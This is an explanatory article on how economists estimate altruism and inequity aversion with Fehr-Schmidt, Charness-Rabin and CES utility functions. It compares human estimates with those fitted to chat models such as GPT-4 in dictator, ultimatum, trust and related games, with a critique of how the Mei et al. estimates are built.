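# Altruism and inequity aversion estimated for chat models, compared with people

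## How concern for others is measured, and what people show

Social preferences are preferences about what other people receive. For example, a person may give up money to raise or lower a stranger's earnings. Economists study these preferences with short games played for real stakes and summarise the results in a few fitted numbers: the weight a player puts on the other's payoff, how much the player dislikes having less than the other, and how much the player dislikes having more. Altruism means a positive weight on the other's payoff, and inequity aversion means a dislike of gaps in either direction.

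Since 2023, researchers have given the same games to chat models, AI systems such as ChatGPT that answer written prompts, and estimated the same numbers from their answers. One study compares a chat model with 88,595 people who played in classrooms. The conclusions from such a comparison depend on the formula used to estimate the numbers and on which people the model is compared with.

### The dictator game and the ultimatum game

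In the dictator game, one player, the dictator, divides a sum of money between themselves and a passive recipient. A dictator who cares only about their own money keeps all of it. People in this role give away around 20 percent on average, according to *Social Preferences*, a review of three decades of research by Fehr and Charness (2023). Few people give close to that average. In a 1994 experiment by Robert Forsythe and colleagues, about 20 percent of dictators gave nothing, about 20 percent gave exactly half, and the rest gave something in between. James Andreoni and John Miller found more people at the extremes, with roughly 40 percent giving nothing and 40 percent giving half. Hardly anyone in either experiment gave more than half.

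In the ultimatum game, a proposer offers a split, and if the responder rejects it, both get nothing. A responder who wants only money would accept any positive amount, and a proposer who wants only money and knows this would offer next to nothing. But most people offer much more, and responders often reject low offers. In *A Theory of Fairness, Competition and Cooperation*, Fehr and Schmidt (1999) collected 875 offers from earlier experiments. Of these, 71 percent gave the responder between 40 and 50 percent of the pot, and fewer than 4 percent gave less than 20 percent. The pattern held when the stakes were high, including in an Indonesian experiment where the pot was worth three months of the players' income.

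Experimenters usually have people play these games once, with an anonymous partner, so that nobody can be generous in the hope of a later favour or a better reputation. A proposer's offer is still a poor measure of kindness, because it reflects both concern for the responder and fear of rejection. Economists infer preferences more directly from a dictator's choice, because the recipient cannot reject it.

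### Four utility functions

A utility function assigns a number to each outcome, and the player prefers the outcome with the higher number. Write x for the player's own payoff and y for the other's. The simplest way to bring in the other person is a weighted sum:

U = (1 − w)·x + w·y

Here w is the weight on the other's payoff. At 0 the player is selfish, at 0.5 the player values both payoffs equally, and at 1 only the other person's payoff matters. The formula is easy to fit, but it fails to explain how people play either game. Suppose a dictator has a pot of 1 and gives away s. Utility is then (1 − w)(1 − s) + w·s, which simplifies to (1 − w) + (2w − 1)·s, a straight line in s. The dictator keeps everything if w is below 0.5 and gives everything away if w is above it. An even split is optimal only when w is exactly 0.5, and then so is every other division. The formula also can't explain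 rejections in the ultimatum game, since a player with a w between 0 and 1 never gains by reducing both payoffs to zero. A negative w would explain the rejections but not the gifts.

Fehr and Schmidt's answer was to let the player care about the gap between the two payoffs. For two players:

U = x − α·max(y − x, 0) − β·max(x − y, 0)

Only one of the two penalties can apply at a time. The envy parameter α is the utility a player loses for each unit they are behind, and the guilt parameter β is the utility they lose for each unit they are ahead. Fehr and Schmidt assume that β is at least 0 and less than 1, and that α is at least as large as β, so being behind reduces utility at least as much as being ahead by the same amount. A player with β = 0.5 who is ahead is indifferent between keeping a dollar and giving it to the other player. With β = 1, the player would throw away a dollar just to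 reduce their lead, which Fehr and Schmidt considered implausible and ruled out. They set no upper limit on α. A player who is behind will pay a dollar if doing so costs the other player at least (1 + α)/α dollars, which is 2 dollars at α = 1 and 1.25 dollars at α = 4.

In 2002 Charness and Rabin, in *Understanding Social Preferences with Simple Tests*, went back to the weighted sum but let the weight change with the player's position:

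U = (1 − ρ)·x + ρ·y when the player is ahead

U = (1 − σ)·x + σ·y when the player is behind

The weight on the other's payoff is ρ when the player is ahead and σ when the player is behind. The full version has a further term that lowers both weights once the other player has behaved badly. Without that term, this is the Fehr-Schmidt function in another notation. When the player is ahead, the Fehr-Schmidt formula is x − β(x − y), which rearranges to (1 − β)·x + β·y. When the player is behind, it is x − α(y − x), or (1 + α)·x − α·y. Matching the terms gives ρ = β and σ = −α. The plain weighted sum is the special case in which ρ and σ both equal w.

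The two theories permit different ranges of values for ρ and σ. Inequity aversion requires a positive ρ and a negative σ, so the player helps those who have less and would pay to reduce the payoffs of those who have more. Charness and Rabin favoured what they call social-welfare preferences, where both weights are positive and ρ is larger, so the player wants everyone to have more but cares most about whoever has least. If both weights are negative, the player is competitive or spiteful. Sign conventions differ between papers. Fehr and Charness use α for the weight when behind, so an inequity-averse person has a negative α in their notation and a positive one in Fehr and Schmidt's.

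The last function has constant elasticity of substitution, or CES:

U = [(1 − w)·xʳ + w·yʳ]^(1/r), with r no greater than 1

The weight w means the same as before. The curvature r describes how the player trades equality against the total. At r = 1 the formula is again the weighted sum, and the player will accept any gap between the payoffs if the total, weighted by w, is high enough. As r falls, the player becomes less willing to accept a gap, and in the limit of very negative r only the smaller payoff counts. Neither Charness and Rabin's social-welfare preferences nor the CES function allows spite, because neither gives negative weight to either player's payoff. A CES player therefore accepts every positive ultimatum offer.

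Economists usually estimate the CES function from a budget-set task, a dictator game repeated at different prices of giving, as in Andreoni and Miller's experiments. Suppose each unit the dictator gives up puts k units in the recipient's hands. The best choice then satisfies

y/x = [k·w/(1 − w)]^(1/(1 − r))

The price of giving has to vary, because a single division of a fixed pot cannot separate the weight from the curvature. Suppose a dictator gives away 20 percent at k = 1, so that y/x is 0.25. That gift fits a weight of 0.2 with r near 0, a weight of one third with r = 0.5, or a weight of about 0.06 with r = −1. Players with these three sets of values would respond differently to a change in k. When giving becomes cheaper, someone with a positive r gives up more because each unit now does more good, while someone with a negative r gives up less because a smaller sacrifice is enough to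 bring the recipient up.

### What an equal split and a rejection reveal

The Fehr-Schmidt function has the same difficulty with a fixed pot in a sharper form. Let the dictator give s out of 1, with s no more than half. The dictator keeps 1 − s and is ahead by 1 − 2s, so

U = (1 − s) − β(1 − 2s) = (1 − β) + (2β − 1)·s

If β is below 0.5, the dictator's utility falls with every cent given, so the dictator gives nothing. If β is above 0.5, utility rises until the split is even, then falls, because a dictator who gives more than half loses money and also ends up with less than the other player. An equal split therefore shows only that β is at least 0.5, since players with β = 0.51 and β = 0.95 would both choose it. A gift of zero is consistent with any β from 0 to 0.5. Neither choice shows anything about envy, because the dictator never ends up with less than the other player.

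This derivation also implies that dictators give an amount strictly between nothing and half only if β is exactly 0.5, but about 60 percent of Forsythe's dictators gave such amounts. Fehr and Schmidt acknowledged this failure of the model and suggested making the guilt term nonlinear, but most later studies kept the linear version because it is easy to estimate.

Varying the price of giving narrows the bound on β. Suppose a player who is ahead, and will stay ahead, can pay c to give the other player 1. Paying lowers the player's utility by (1 − β)·c and raises it by β, so the player pays if β is at least c/(1 + c). This cut-off is 0.5 when c = 1, which matches the fixed-pot result. It is 0.2 when c = 0.25 and 0.75 when c = 3. Someone who gives at a price of 0.25 but refuses at a price of 1 therefore has a β between 0.2 and 0.5. If the player answers consistently, testing enough prices can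 make this range as narrow as needed.

Envy shows itself in the responder's decisions. A responder offered s, with s below half, gets s by accepting and is then behind by 1 − 2s. Rejecting yields zero for both players and so a utility of zero. Accepting is worthwhile if

s − α(1 − 2s) ≥ 0, which is the same as s ≥ α/(1 + 2α)

This acceptance threshold is 0 for a player without envy, one quarter at α = 0.5, one third at α = 1 and four ninths at α = 4. It never reaches one half. An offer of half or more is always acceptable, because a player could remove an advantage only by destroying the whole pot.

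Solving the formula for α gives α = s/(1 − 2s), where s is now the lowest offer the responder accepts. The estimate becomes unstable as s approaches half. A threshold of 0.40 gives an α of 2, 0.45 gives 4.5, and 0.49 gives 24.5. Small differences in how often someone rejects nearly equal offers therefore produce very large differences in estimated envy, and a few responders who reject such offers can raise the average for a whole sample.

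Offers depend on what the proposer expects responders to accept. Suppose that 30 percent of responders accept anything, 30 percent require at least a quarter of the pot, 30 percent require a third and 10 percent require four ninths. A selfish proposer who knows this does best by offering a third. 90 percent of responders accept that offer, so the proposer's expected payoff is 0.6 of the pot, compared with 0.45 for offering a quarter. An offer of a third can therefore seem considerate even when the proposer's β is zero.

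### From choices to estimates

All these derivations assume a player who never slips. Real players do: they choose one way on Monday and another on Tuesday, or misread an option. A random utility model makes room for this by having the player pick the better option more often but not always. For two options, Charness and Rabin used the standard logit form:

P(option 1) = exp(γU₁) / [exp(γU₁) + exp(γU₂)]

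The precision γ measures how sharply choices respond to differences in utility. At γ = 0 the player chooses at random, and at a very high γ the player almost never takes the worse option. To estimate preferences and noise together, the researcher tries out values of ρ, σ and γ and keeps the set that makes people's observed choices most probable. If a player's choices are perfectly consistent, raising γ always improves the fit, and the choices only place bounds on the weights, just as an equal split does for β.

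Charness and Rabin applied this model to 903 decisions by participants in Barcelona and Berkeley, most of them students. With a single weight for all situations, the estimate was 0.21. The model fitted far better when the weight could depend on whether the participant had more or less than the other person, with ρ at about 0.42, σ indistinguishable from zero and γ at 0.014 per unit of lab money. As a group, participants cared a good deal about someone who had less than they did and hardly at all about someone who had more.

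Two of their dictator games show how well such a fit describes behaviour. In one, the player could take 700 and leave the other 200, or give both 600. With ρ at 0.42, the unequal option is worth 490 and the equal one 600, so the fitted model predicts that about 82 percent of players would choose the equal option. In the experiment, 73 percent did. In the other game, the player could take 600 and leave the other 300, or take 500 and give the other 700. The model predicts that 59 percent would choose the generous option, but only 33 percent did. A single set of weights, fitted to several hundred people across many games, can be right on average and still be far off in a particular game.

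### Human averages

Fehr and Schmidt chose a distribution of parameters to reproduce the known facts about ultimatum bargaining, rather than estimating it in this way, and then checked it against other games. For envy, they put 30 percent of people at 0, 30 percent at 0.5, 30 percent at 1 and 10 percent at 4. These values imply the thresholds in the proposer's example above. For guilt, they worked back from the offers, about 40 percent of which were even splits, and put 30 percent of people at 0, 30 percent at 0.25 and 40 percent at 0.6. The means are 0.85 for envy and 0.315 for guilt. Almost half of the envy mean comes from the 10 percent of people at 4, where the threshold formula is least reliable.

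Comparing a chat model with people by their mean guilt (β) can mislead. In a dictator game, a single player with the human mean of β = 0.315 gives nothing, but the population with that mean gives 20 percent on average, because the 40 percent of its members with β = 0.6 give half. A chat model whose fitted guilt exactly matched the human mean could therefore give nothing, well below the average human gift.

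Salvatore Nunnari and Massimiliano Pozzi, economists at Bocconi University in Milan, have pooled measurements of people's concern for others made since 1999. *Meta-Analysis of Inequality Aversion Estimates* (Nunnari and Pozzi, 2022) drew 85 estimates from 26 articles. By December 2022, *Meta-Analysis of Distributional Preferences Estimates* (Nunnari and Pozzi, 2022) covered 289 estimates from 40 articles. Fehr and Charness cite a third set of figures from the same project, with separate means for dictator experiments and for games in which the other side also makes decisions.

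| Source | Basis | Envy (α) | Guilt (β) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fehr and Schmidt | Distribution chosen to match ultimatum play | 0.85 | 0.315 |
| Nunnari and Pozzi, July 2022 | 85 estimates, 26 articles | 0.426 (0.240 to 0.620) | 0.290 (0.212 to 0.366) |
| Nunnari and Pozzi, December 2022 | 289 estimates, 40 articles | 0.467 (0.302 to 0.642) | 0.331 (0.266 to 0.396) |
| Figures cited by Fehr and Charness | 297 estimates, 41 articles | 0.434 | 0.337 |
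| The same, dictator experiments only | | 0.266 | 0.387 |
| The same, strategic games only | | 0.727 | 0.214 |

*Mean estimates for people, in Fehr and Schmidt's sign convention. Brackets give 95 percent probability intervals.*

The pooled guilt estimates are close to what Fehr and Schmidt assumed in 1999, but the pooled envy estimates are only about half as large as they assumed. A fitted envy of 0.8 would therefore be ordinary by Fehr and Schmidt's distribution but high by the meta-analysis. Estimates from individual studies differ much more from the 1999 values. Mariana Blanco, Dirk Engelmann and Hans-Theo Normann (2011), whose estimates theorists often use as a benchmark, reported means of 1.18 for envy and 0.47 for guilt from ultimatum and dictator games.

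The estimates vary more with the type of task than with anything else in the table. Envy is nearly three times as large in strategic games as in dictator experiments, and guilt is a little over half as large. One explanation is that a responder who rejects a low offer may be punishing the proposer for making it, so the fitted α would include retaliation as well as dislike of being behind. Charness and Rabin tested this directly by having 36 people choose between 200 for themselves with 800 for another person, and nothing for either. Nobody had made an offer that they could punish, and all 36 took the 200. But when people faced the same choice after another player had passed up an even split, only 9 to 12 percent chose nothing for both, so retaliation alone does not obviously explain the rejection rates in ultimatum experiments. Nunnari and Pozzi interpret the gap between tasks as support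 for the view that α reflects both motives in strategic settings.

Their raw data fit the original assumptions only loosely. In the December version, about 40 percent of the envy estimates are zero or negative, meaning that people do not mind being behind or are glad to see the other do better. The median estimate from individual choices is slightly below zero. Fehr and Schmidt assumed that envy is stronger than guilt, but guilt was at least as large as envy in 83 of the 140 cases where a study supplied both parameters. The average guilt parameter also differs by region, at about 0.48 in samples from France, Italy, Spain and Turkey and about 0.28 in samples from the United States and northern Europe.

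### Preference types

An average may fit no one in a population, so many economists sort people into preference types, groups with similar fitted parameters. Adrian Bruhin, Ernst Fehr and Daniel Schunk (2019) did this with a finite-mixture model, in which the researcher fixes the number of types and estimates each type's parameters and share of the sample. In one set of their results, which Nunnari and Pozzi reproduce, the three types had envy parameters of −0.159 (40.5 percent of people), −0.065 (47.4 percent) and 0.437 (12.1 percent). A negative envy parameter is a positive weight on the payoff of someone who is ahead. So nearly nine in ten people were mildly well disposed even towards a richer partner, and about one in eight strongly disliked being behind. The weighted average is −0.042, which alone would make people look almost indifferent to the payoff of someone who is ahead.

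Fehr and Charness compare how common each type is across larger and more varied samples. Most of the studies use Rudolf Kerschbamer's Equality Equivalence Test, in which people repeatedly choose between an equal split and an unequal one that leaves them either ahead or behind. A person's type depends on whether the weight they put on the other's payoff is positive, zero or negative in each position. Altruists have a positive weight in at least one position and a negative weight in neither. Inequality-averse people have a positive weight when ahead and a negative one when behind. Other studies use a clustering algorithm to find the groups, which places the few spiteful people in the selfish or the inequality-averse cluster.

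| Sample | Method | Altruistic | Inequality-averse | Spiteful | Selfish |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five student samples, Austria, Germany and Poland | Test | 28 to 50% | 7 to 12% | 2 to 10% | 29 to 58% |
| Denmark, 885 people | Test | 47.1% | 23.2% | 8.6% | 20.0% |
| Germany, 2,794 people | Test | 13.4% | 64.8% | 14.0% | 5.0% |
| United States, 1,000 people | Test | 27.5% | 41.9% | 8.3% | 16.6% |
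| Denmark, 3,691 people | Clustering | 30.2% | 37.3% | – | 32.5% |
| Switzerland, 816 people (2017) | Clustering | 34.4% | 50.8% | – | 14.8% |
| Switzerland, 916 people (2020) | Clustering | 30.5% | 45.5% | – | 24.0% |

*Shares of preference types, from the comparison by Fehr and Charness. Some rows leave a few people unclassified.*

*Social Preferences* (Fehr and Charness, 2025), the journal version of the review, concludes that a large majority of people have some form of social preference and only a minority are purely selfish. The broad samples support this, though the share of selfish people ranges from 5 percent to almost a third. Part of that range comes from the method. The share differs by more than twelve percentage points between the two Danish samples, and the test counts a person with a tiny positive weight as an altruist, the same as a person who would give half their money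 away. When the same German panel took the test again two years later, the shares were nearly the same, so the differences between samples are unlikely to be noise alone.

Students are more often selfish than the general public and much less often inequality-averse, while altruists are if anything more common among them. The December meta-analysis, by contrast, found no difference in average envy or guilt between college students and other adults. Both findings could hold if the mix of types differs between the groups but the averages don't, though the meta-analysis result may also reflect how few of its studies used representative samples. Ernst Fehr, Michael Naef and Klaus Schmidt (2006) found that most economics and business students preferred a larger total to an equal division, while most students of other subjects and most junior bank employees preferred the equal division. Laboratory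 experiments have drawn heavily on students, often economics students, so a chat model that seems to favor equality unusually strongly compared with a laboratory sample may look ordinary compared with the German public.

The same person's weights can change with where the money came from. Dictators keep more when they have earned the pot or won the role in a quiz, and they give more when the recipient earned the money. Fehr and Schmidt assumed equality as the reference point for laboratory strangers who arrive as equals, receive their roles by chance and divide a windfall.

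## ChatGPT compared with 88,595 classroom players

Qiaozhu Mei, Yutong Xie, Walter Yuan and Matthew Jackson (2023) compared two OpenAI models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, with 88,595 people by having the models play six games that students had already played in class. The *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* published the study in 2024 as *A Turing test of whether AI chatbots are behaviorally similar to humans*. OpenAI has long since replaced both models, which date from March 2023, but later studies have reused the method and the human data.

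The paper concludes that the chatbots act as if they were maximizing an even average of their own and their partner's payoffs. The chatbots' choices were certainly generous, but the evidence for an even average is much weaker, because in several of the games any player's choices would fit it.

### The players and the games

The human data come from MobLab Classroom, an online platform for running economics experiments, and cover 15,236 sessions in 59 countries between 2015 and 2023. Most of the players were college and high school students, and about three in five sessions were in the United States. A model can look more generous compared with a student sample like this one than it would compared with the general public.

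The six games were:

- **Dictator game:** the pot is $100.
- **Ultimatum game:** the pot is again $100, and the responder names the smallest offer they would accept.
- **Trust game:** an investor sends any part of $100 to a banker. The amount triples on the way, and the banker decides how much to return.
- **Public goods game:** four players have $20 each and choose how much to contribute. Every player then receives half of the group's total contribution.
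- **Prisoner's dilemma:** over five rounds, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. They get $400 each if both cooperate and $300 each if both defect. If only one defects, that player gets $700 and the other gets nothing.
- **Bomb risk game:** the player opens up to 100 boxes, earns money for each, and loses everything if one holds the bomb. It measures attitudes to risk and has no second player, so it says nothing about w.

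Each chatbot played each role in 30 separate sessions, with extra sessions for the bomb game and the prisoner's dilemma. The researchers kept the default settings, including the instruction "You are a helpful assistant." They could not pay the chatbots, so they asked what each would do.

GPT-4 gave away $50 in every dictator session, while GPT-3.5 gave an average of $35 and people an average of $26. As bankers holding $150 after a $50 investment, people returned $59 on average, GPT-4 $89 and GPT-3.5 $113. In the first round of the prisoner's dilemma, 45 percent of people cooperated, while GPT-3.5 cooperated in 77 percent of sessions and GPT-4 in 92 percent. Many people kept everything as dictators or bankers, or contributed nothing to the public good, but neither chatbot did any of these in any session.

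### Which choice is more typical of people

In their Turing test, Mei and colleagues drew one choice from a chatbot and one from the human pool, then checked which was more common among people. They repeated this 10,000 times. Averaged over the games, GPT-4's choice was more common in 45 percent of draws and less common in 31 percent, with ties in the rest. GPT-3.5's choice was more common in 30 percent and less common in 45 percent. Two randomly chosen people would come out even on average, so GPT-4 did better on this test than a randomly chosen person would.

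The test favors typical choices and doesn't measure variety, so a player who always makes the most common human choice can never lose. As an ultimatum proposer, GPT-4 offered $50 every time. This was also the most common human offer, made by about a third of people, so GPT-4 tied with them and beat everyone else. As a dictator, it also gave $50 every time, but it lost to the 34 percent of people who all made the same, more common choice, presumably keeping the whole $100.

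### Estimating the weight

To estimate preferences, Mei and colleagues began with the weighted sum of the two payoffs. They report the weight on the player's own payoff, b, so w = 1 − b. For each value of b from 0 to 1, in steps of 0.1, they did the following:

1. For every possible action, they calculated the expected payoffs to the player and the partner, with the partner drawn at random from the human pool.
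2. They combined the two payoffs using b and found the highest utility the player could reach, U*.
3. For each action the player actually took, they calculated the shortfall, 1 − U/U*, and squared it.
4. They averaged the squared shortfalls over all the choices and then across games.

The best estimate of b is the value with the smallest average error. It was 0.5 for both chatbots and 0.6 for people, which means w was 0.5 for the chatbots and 0.4 for people. The margin is small, since the pooled errors at b = 0.5 and b = 0.6 differ by no more than 0.01 for either chatbot or for people.

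GPT-4's even split in the dictator game shows how the calculation works. At w = 0.4, a dictator does best by keeping everything, for a utility of 60. An even split is worth 50, which is one sixth less, so the squared error is 0.028. At w = 0.6, a dictator does best by giving everything away, which is also worth 60, so the error is the same. At w = 0.5, every split is worth 50, so the error is zero.

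But every other dictator also fits w = 0.5 perfectly, including the human pool, whose average gift was about half of GPT-4's. So this value cannot explain why GPT-4 chose $50 every time.

The banker role has the same problem, because returning a dollar only moves it from one player to the other. The public goods game has it too, because a dollar contributed costs the player 50 cents and gives each of the others 50 cents, and the calculation counts only one of them as the partner. So in three of the seven roles, w = 0.5 fits any player, whatever they choose.

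| Role | People | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dictator | 0.00 / 0.01 / 0.11 | 0.00 / 0.02 / 0.14 | 0.00 / 0.03 / 0.25 |
| Ultimatum proposer | 0.18 / 0.14 / 0.15 | 0.14 / 0.10 / 0.07 | 0.01 / 0.00 / 0.00 |
| Ultimatum responder | 0.16 / 0.15 / 0.09 | 0.09 / 0.08 / 0.04 | 0.11 / 0.10 / 0.06 |
| Trust investor | 0.20 / 0.18 / 0.19 | 0.19 / 0.18 / 0.22 | 0.13 / 0.14 / 0.20 |
| Trust banker | 0.00 / 0.02 / 0.22 | 0.00 / 0.04 / 0.59 | 0.00 / 0.03 / 0.36 |
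| Public goods | 0.00 / 0.01 / 0.16 | 0.00 / 0.01 / 0.18 | 0.00 / 0.01 / 0.15 |
| Prisoner's dilemma | 0.01 / 0.00 / 0.18 | 0.00 / 0.00 / 0.30 | 0.00 / 0.00 / 0.36 |

*Squared error at w = 0.5, 0.4 and 0, in that order, from Mei and colleagues.*

These three roles pull the pooled estimate towards 0.5 whatever the players do. If we add up the errors in only the other four roles, GPT-3.5 fits best at w = 0.4, the published human value, and GPT-4 fits equally well at 0.4 and 0.5, up to rounding. The headline difference between chatbots and people therefore depends heavily on those three roles.

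### Why everyone looks selfish in the ultimatum game

In the ultimatum game, the best fit for both the chatbots and people was purely selfish (b = 1.0, or w = 0). This seems inconsistent with GPT-4's constant offer of an even split, but that offer was also profitable. Human responders accepted $50 about 92 percent of the time, so GPT-4 earned $46 on average, while human proposers earned $34. A purely selfish proposer who knew the human pool would have made much the same offer. GPT-4's error as a proposer is 0.00 at every w from 0 to 0.4, so we can't tell from the data whether it offered $50 out of fairness or for profit.

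The responder's estimate is a product of the formula, which can explain rejections only with a negative w, and the researchers did not allow negative values. Under that restriction, rejecting a low offer counts as a mistake. The proposer loses more from the rejection than the responder does, so the mistake is smallest when the proposer's payoff is given no weight. The method therefore estimates w = 0 for a responder who turned down $20 to punish the proposer.

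As a responder, GPT-4 would most often accept as little as $1, but in many other sessions it required $50. A single w therefore averages over two clusters of answers.

Pooling the games hides differences between roles. The same model has an estimated w of 0.5 as a dictator and 0 as a proposer, even though it hands over $50 in both roles.

### What the higher human error means

Mei and colleagues also found that a weight of w = 0.5 predicted GPT-4's behaviour best and human behaviour worst. Part of this gap would appear even if each person were perfectly consistent, because a single weight is used to predict thousands of people with different preferences.

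Suppose half of a group of dictators keep everything and the other half give everything away. Their average gift is $50, the same as GPT-4's, but at w = 0.6 their average squared error is 0.056, twice GPT-4's 0.028. The error is larger because the members of the group chose differently from each other, and it doesn't show that any of them was worse at pursuing their own goals. At w = 0, people are easier to predict than the chatbots, with a pooled error of 0.17 against 0.21 for each chatbot.

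### Estimates for each game

The supporting information has a second set of estimates, from a logit model like Charness and Rabin's but without the precision parameter γ. In effect, Mei and colleagues set γ to 1 per dollar. They fitted the model once with the weighted sum and once with a CES utility function with curvature r fixed at 0.5.

| Role | People | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | People, CES | GPT-3.5, CES | GPT-4, CES |
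|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dictator | 0.483 | 0.491 | 0.500 | 0.342 | 0.418 | 0.500 |
| Ultimatum, both roles | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Trust investor | 0.465 | 0.465 | 0.468 | 0.430 | 0.431 | 0.434 |
| Trust banker | 0.496 | 0.512 | 0.504 | 0.525 | 0.700 | 0.605 |
| Public goods | 0.474 | 0.532 | 0.509 | 0.482 | 0.552 | 0.525 |
| Prisoner's dilemma | 0.428 | 0.430 | 0.432 | 0.437 | 0.439 | 0.440 |

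*Logit estimates of w by game, converted from the own-payoff weights of Mei and colleagues.*

With the weighted sum, people and chatbots appear nearly identical in most games because γ = 1 per dollar is a very high precision when the stakes are $100 or more. At w = 0.4, each dollar a dictator gives away lowers utility by 0.2, so under the model, a gift of $50 is about 22,000 times less likely than a gift of nothing. The estimated w for any player who sometimes gives a fair amount must therefore be very close to 0.5.

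In the dictator game, the estimated weight w depends only on the average gift. Average gifts of $26, $35 and $50 give weights of 0.483, 0.491 and 0.500, so nearly doubling the gift raises w by less than 0.02. GPT-4's estimate implies that all 101 whole-dollar splits are equally likely, so the best-fitting model assigns a probability of about 1 percent to the split that GPT-4 chose every time.

The estimates for the prisoner's dilemma are even closer together. Whatever the partner does, cooperating costs the player $300 and gives the partner $400. A player who maximizes the weighted sum therefore cooperates if 400w exceeds 300(1 − w), which means w is above 3/7, or about 0.429. All three estimates are within 0.004 of this value, although GPT-4 cooperated twice as often as people did. The gap between 0.428 and 0.432 is statistically significant, but it is a poor guide to how differently the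 two behaved.

When the partner defected in round one, GPT-4 switched to defection in round two in every session where it had cooperated. A fixed w also cannot explain this switch by itself, because the payoffs had not changed. GPT-4 may have been retaliating or trying to win back cooperation in the remaining rounds. By round three, it was cooperating again in most sessions, even if the partner had kept defecting.

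### What changes with a curved utility function

The CES function handles the dictator game better because it penalises unequal outcomes. At w = 0.5 and r = 0.5, an even split is the single best choice, and w = 0.5 no longer fits everyone. The shortfall method now gives a best fit of w = 0.3 for people, while GPT-4 fits almost perfectly anywhere from 0.4 to 0.6 and GPT-3.5 at 0.4 or 0.5. The logit estimate is also lower for people (0.342) than for GPT-4 (0.500).

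GPT-4 appears to have given more weight to the other player than people did, but the size of the gap is less certain because Mei and colleagues assumed a curvature and tested only one price of giving. GPT-4's even split gives a best-fitting weight (w) of 0.5 at any curvature (r) below 1, but the human estimate would change with r. When errors are pooled across games, the best-fitting w is still 0.5 for the chatbots and 0.4 for people.

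The banker's estimates rise above 0.5, which would mean caring more about the other player than about oneself. A more ordinary explanation is that bankers may return money out of obligation, which neither utility function includes. GPT-4's most common response to a $50 investment was to return the $50 plus half the profit, $100 in all. Since the investor had also kept $50, this left the investor with $150 and the banker with $50. People also left the investor ahead on average.

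### One subject and its prompt

The human distributions in this study contain mostly one choice from each of many people, whereas a chatbot's distribution contains repeated choices by one subject. Mei and colleagues say this makes the difference between the distributions uninformative, and that a single person asked the same question 30 times might vary just as little. The same caution applies to w, because the human value of 0.4 is a compromise between many people, some of them wholly selfish, while the chatbot's value describes one player.

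In later slides, *AI Behavioral Science*, Mei, Xie and colleagues again treat a default model as a single subject and widen its range of behaviour by changing its instructions. They used descriptions of a generous, a fair and a self-interested character to elicit gifts of 70, 50 and 30 percent in the dictator game.

Smaller changes to the prompt could also affect the models' choices. GPT-3.5's average gift rose from $35 to $46 when the prompt asked it to explain its choice, and to $42 when the prompt mentioned a game host who handed over the money. GPT-4 gave $50 regardless. As an ultimatum responder, though, GPT-4 usually accepted $1 when told that it was a mathematician and usually demanded $50 when told that it was a legislator. In the Fehr-Schmidt model, accepting $1 implies an envy parameter α of about 0.01, while no finite α is large enough to explain demanding $50.

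### Later models and the same human pool

In a follow-up, *How Different AI Chatbots Behave?*, Xie, Liu and colleagues (2024) collected 50 valid responses per game from each of a larger group of models. Their main results cover GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 405B, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Mistral Large 2. The pooled estimates were again w = 0.5 for the chatbots and 0.4 for people, with or without curvature. The researchers used the same games and formulas, so these matching estimates are subject to the same built-in pull towards 0.5.

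Results vary more in the individual games. Four of the five models have an estimated w of 0 as ultimatum proposers, while Gemini 1.5 Pro has 0.497 because it often offered $90 or more. Fear of rejection can't plausibly justify such offers, since most people accept $50. Yet Gemini was the least generous of the five in the public goods game, with a w of 0.394, below the human 0.474. It also cooperated least in the prisoner's dilemma, 60 percent of the time, while Llama, Claude and Mistral always cooperated.

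Xie and colleagues also measured how much each player's error curve changed from game to game, with higher scores meaning less consistency. The human pool scored 0.114, the five main models scored between 0.108 and 0.143, and Llama 3 70B, an older model, scored 0.205. Each main model, answering the same few questions, was roughly as inconsistent across games as thousands of different people pooled together. A w fitted to one game therefore may not reliably predict what the model will do in another.

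Wang, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models*, ran four of the games on GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, with 100 valid responses per role. They compared choices directly, without fitting a utility function. GPT-4o, DeepSeek and Qwen gave more than people in the dictator game, and GPT-4o gave $50 every time. As a responder, GPT-4o accepted $1 in all 100 sessions. In the public goods game, DeepSeek contributed more than people, but Qwen contributed less.

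Answers from the two large models, GPT-4o and DeepSeek, varied less than those from people or the smaller models, Llama and Qwen. Averaged over the five roles and expressed as a share of the possible range, the standard deviation was 0.231 for people, 0.218 for Llama, 0.110 for Qwen, 0.054 for GPT-4o and 0.030 for DeepSeek. Offering 21 options instead of asking for a free numerical answer significantly changed the average choice in 11 of 20 combinations of model and role. Assigning a persona, such as an age or an occupation, significantly changed it in 36 percent of tests.

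Two studies from 2026 update the comparison, though neither estimates w. In *BehaviorBench*, Huang, Xie and colleagues (2026) cleaned the MobLab records, leaving 76,035 people, and asked newer models for their first move in each game. They measured the gap to the human distribution with the Wasserstein distance, the average distance that answers would have to move to turn one distribution into the other. For a model that always gives $50, this is the average difference between people's gifts and $50.

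On a scale of 0 to 100, two samples of people would differ by about 2 points. Gemini 3.1 Pro differed from people by 21.3 points, GPT-5.6 Sol by 24.9 and Claude Opus 5 by 26.7. GPT-4.1, a model from 2025, differed by 27.5, so models released a year or more later were only slightly closer to people. These averages include the bomb game and a number-guessing contest, so they don't measure generosity alone.

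In *Decision Models as Scalable Economic Surrogates that Capture Human Variation*, Saxena, Caccioli and del Rio-Chanona (2026) tested GPT-6 Sol, Gemini 4 Argon, Claude Haiku 5.5 and five other chat models on all the games except the prisoner's dilemma. Each model answered 50 times per role, and the researchers sorted the answers into ten equal ranges. Several models again beat people on the Turing test, but every one of them was further from the human distribution than a program that picked among the ten ranges at random, GPT-6 Sol by about 16 points and Gemini 4 Argon by about 15. Random choice does well here because people's answers in some games are spread almost evenly across the range.

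## Giving at different prices: GPT-3.5 and a US sample

Mei and colleagues tested only one price of giving, so they had to assume a curvature. Researchers can use a budget-set task to estimate both the weight and the curvature from the same player's choices. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2023) made these estimates for GPT-3.5 and a representative sample of Americans in *The Emergence of Economic Rationality of GPT*.

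The fitted weight on the other person's payoff (w) was 0.49 for GPT-3.5 and 0.27 for people, and repeated runs of the model varied much less than people did. But a simple rule for dividing points also matches the model's numbers, and that rule would fit the model's choices between meat and tomatoes just as well. The model's consistency broke down when the researchers stated the same prices in different words.

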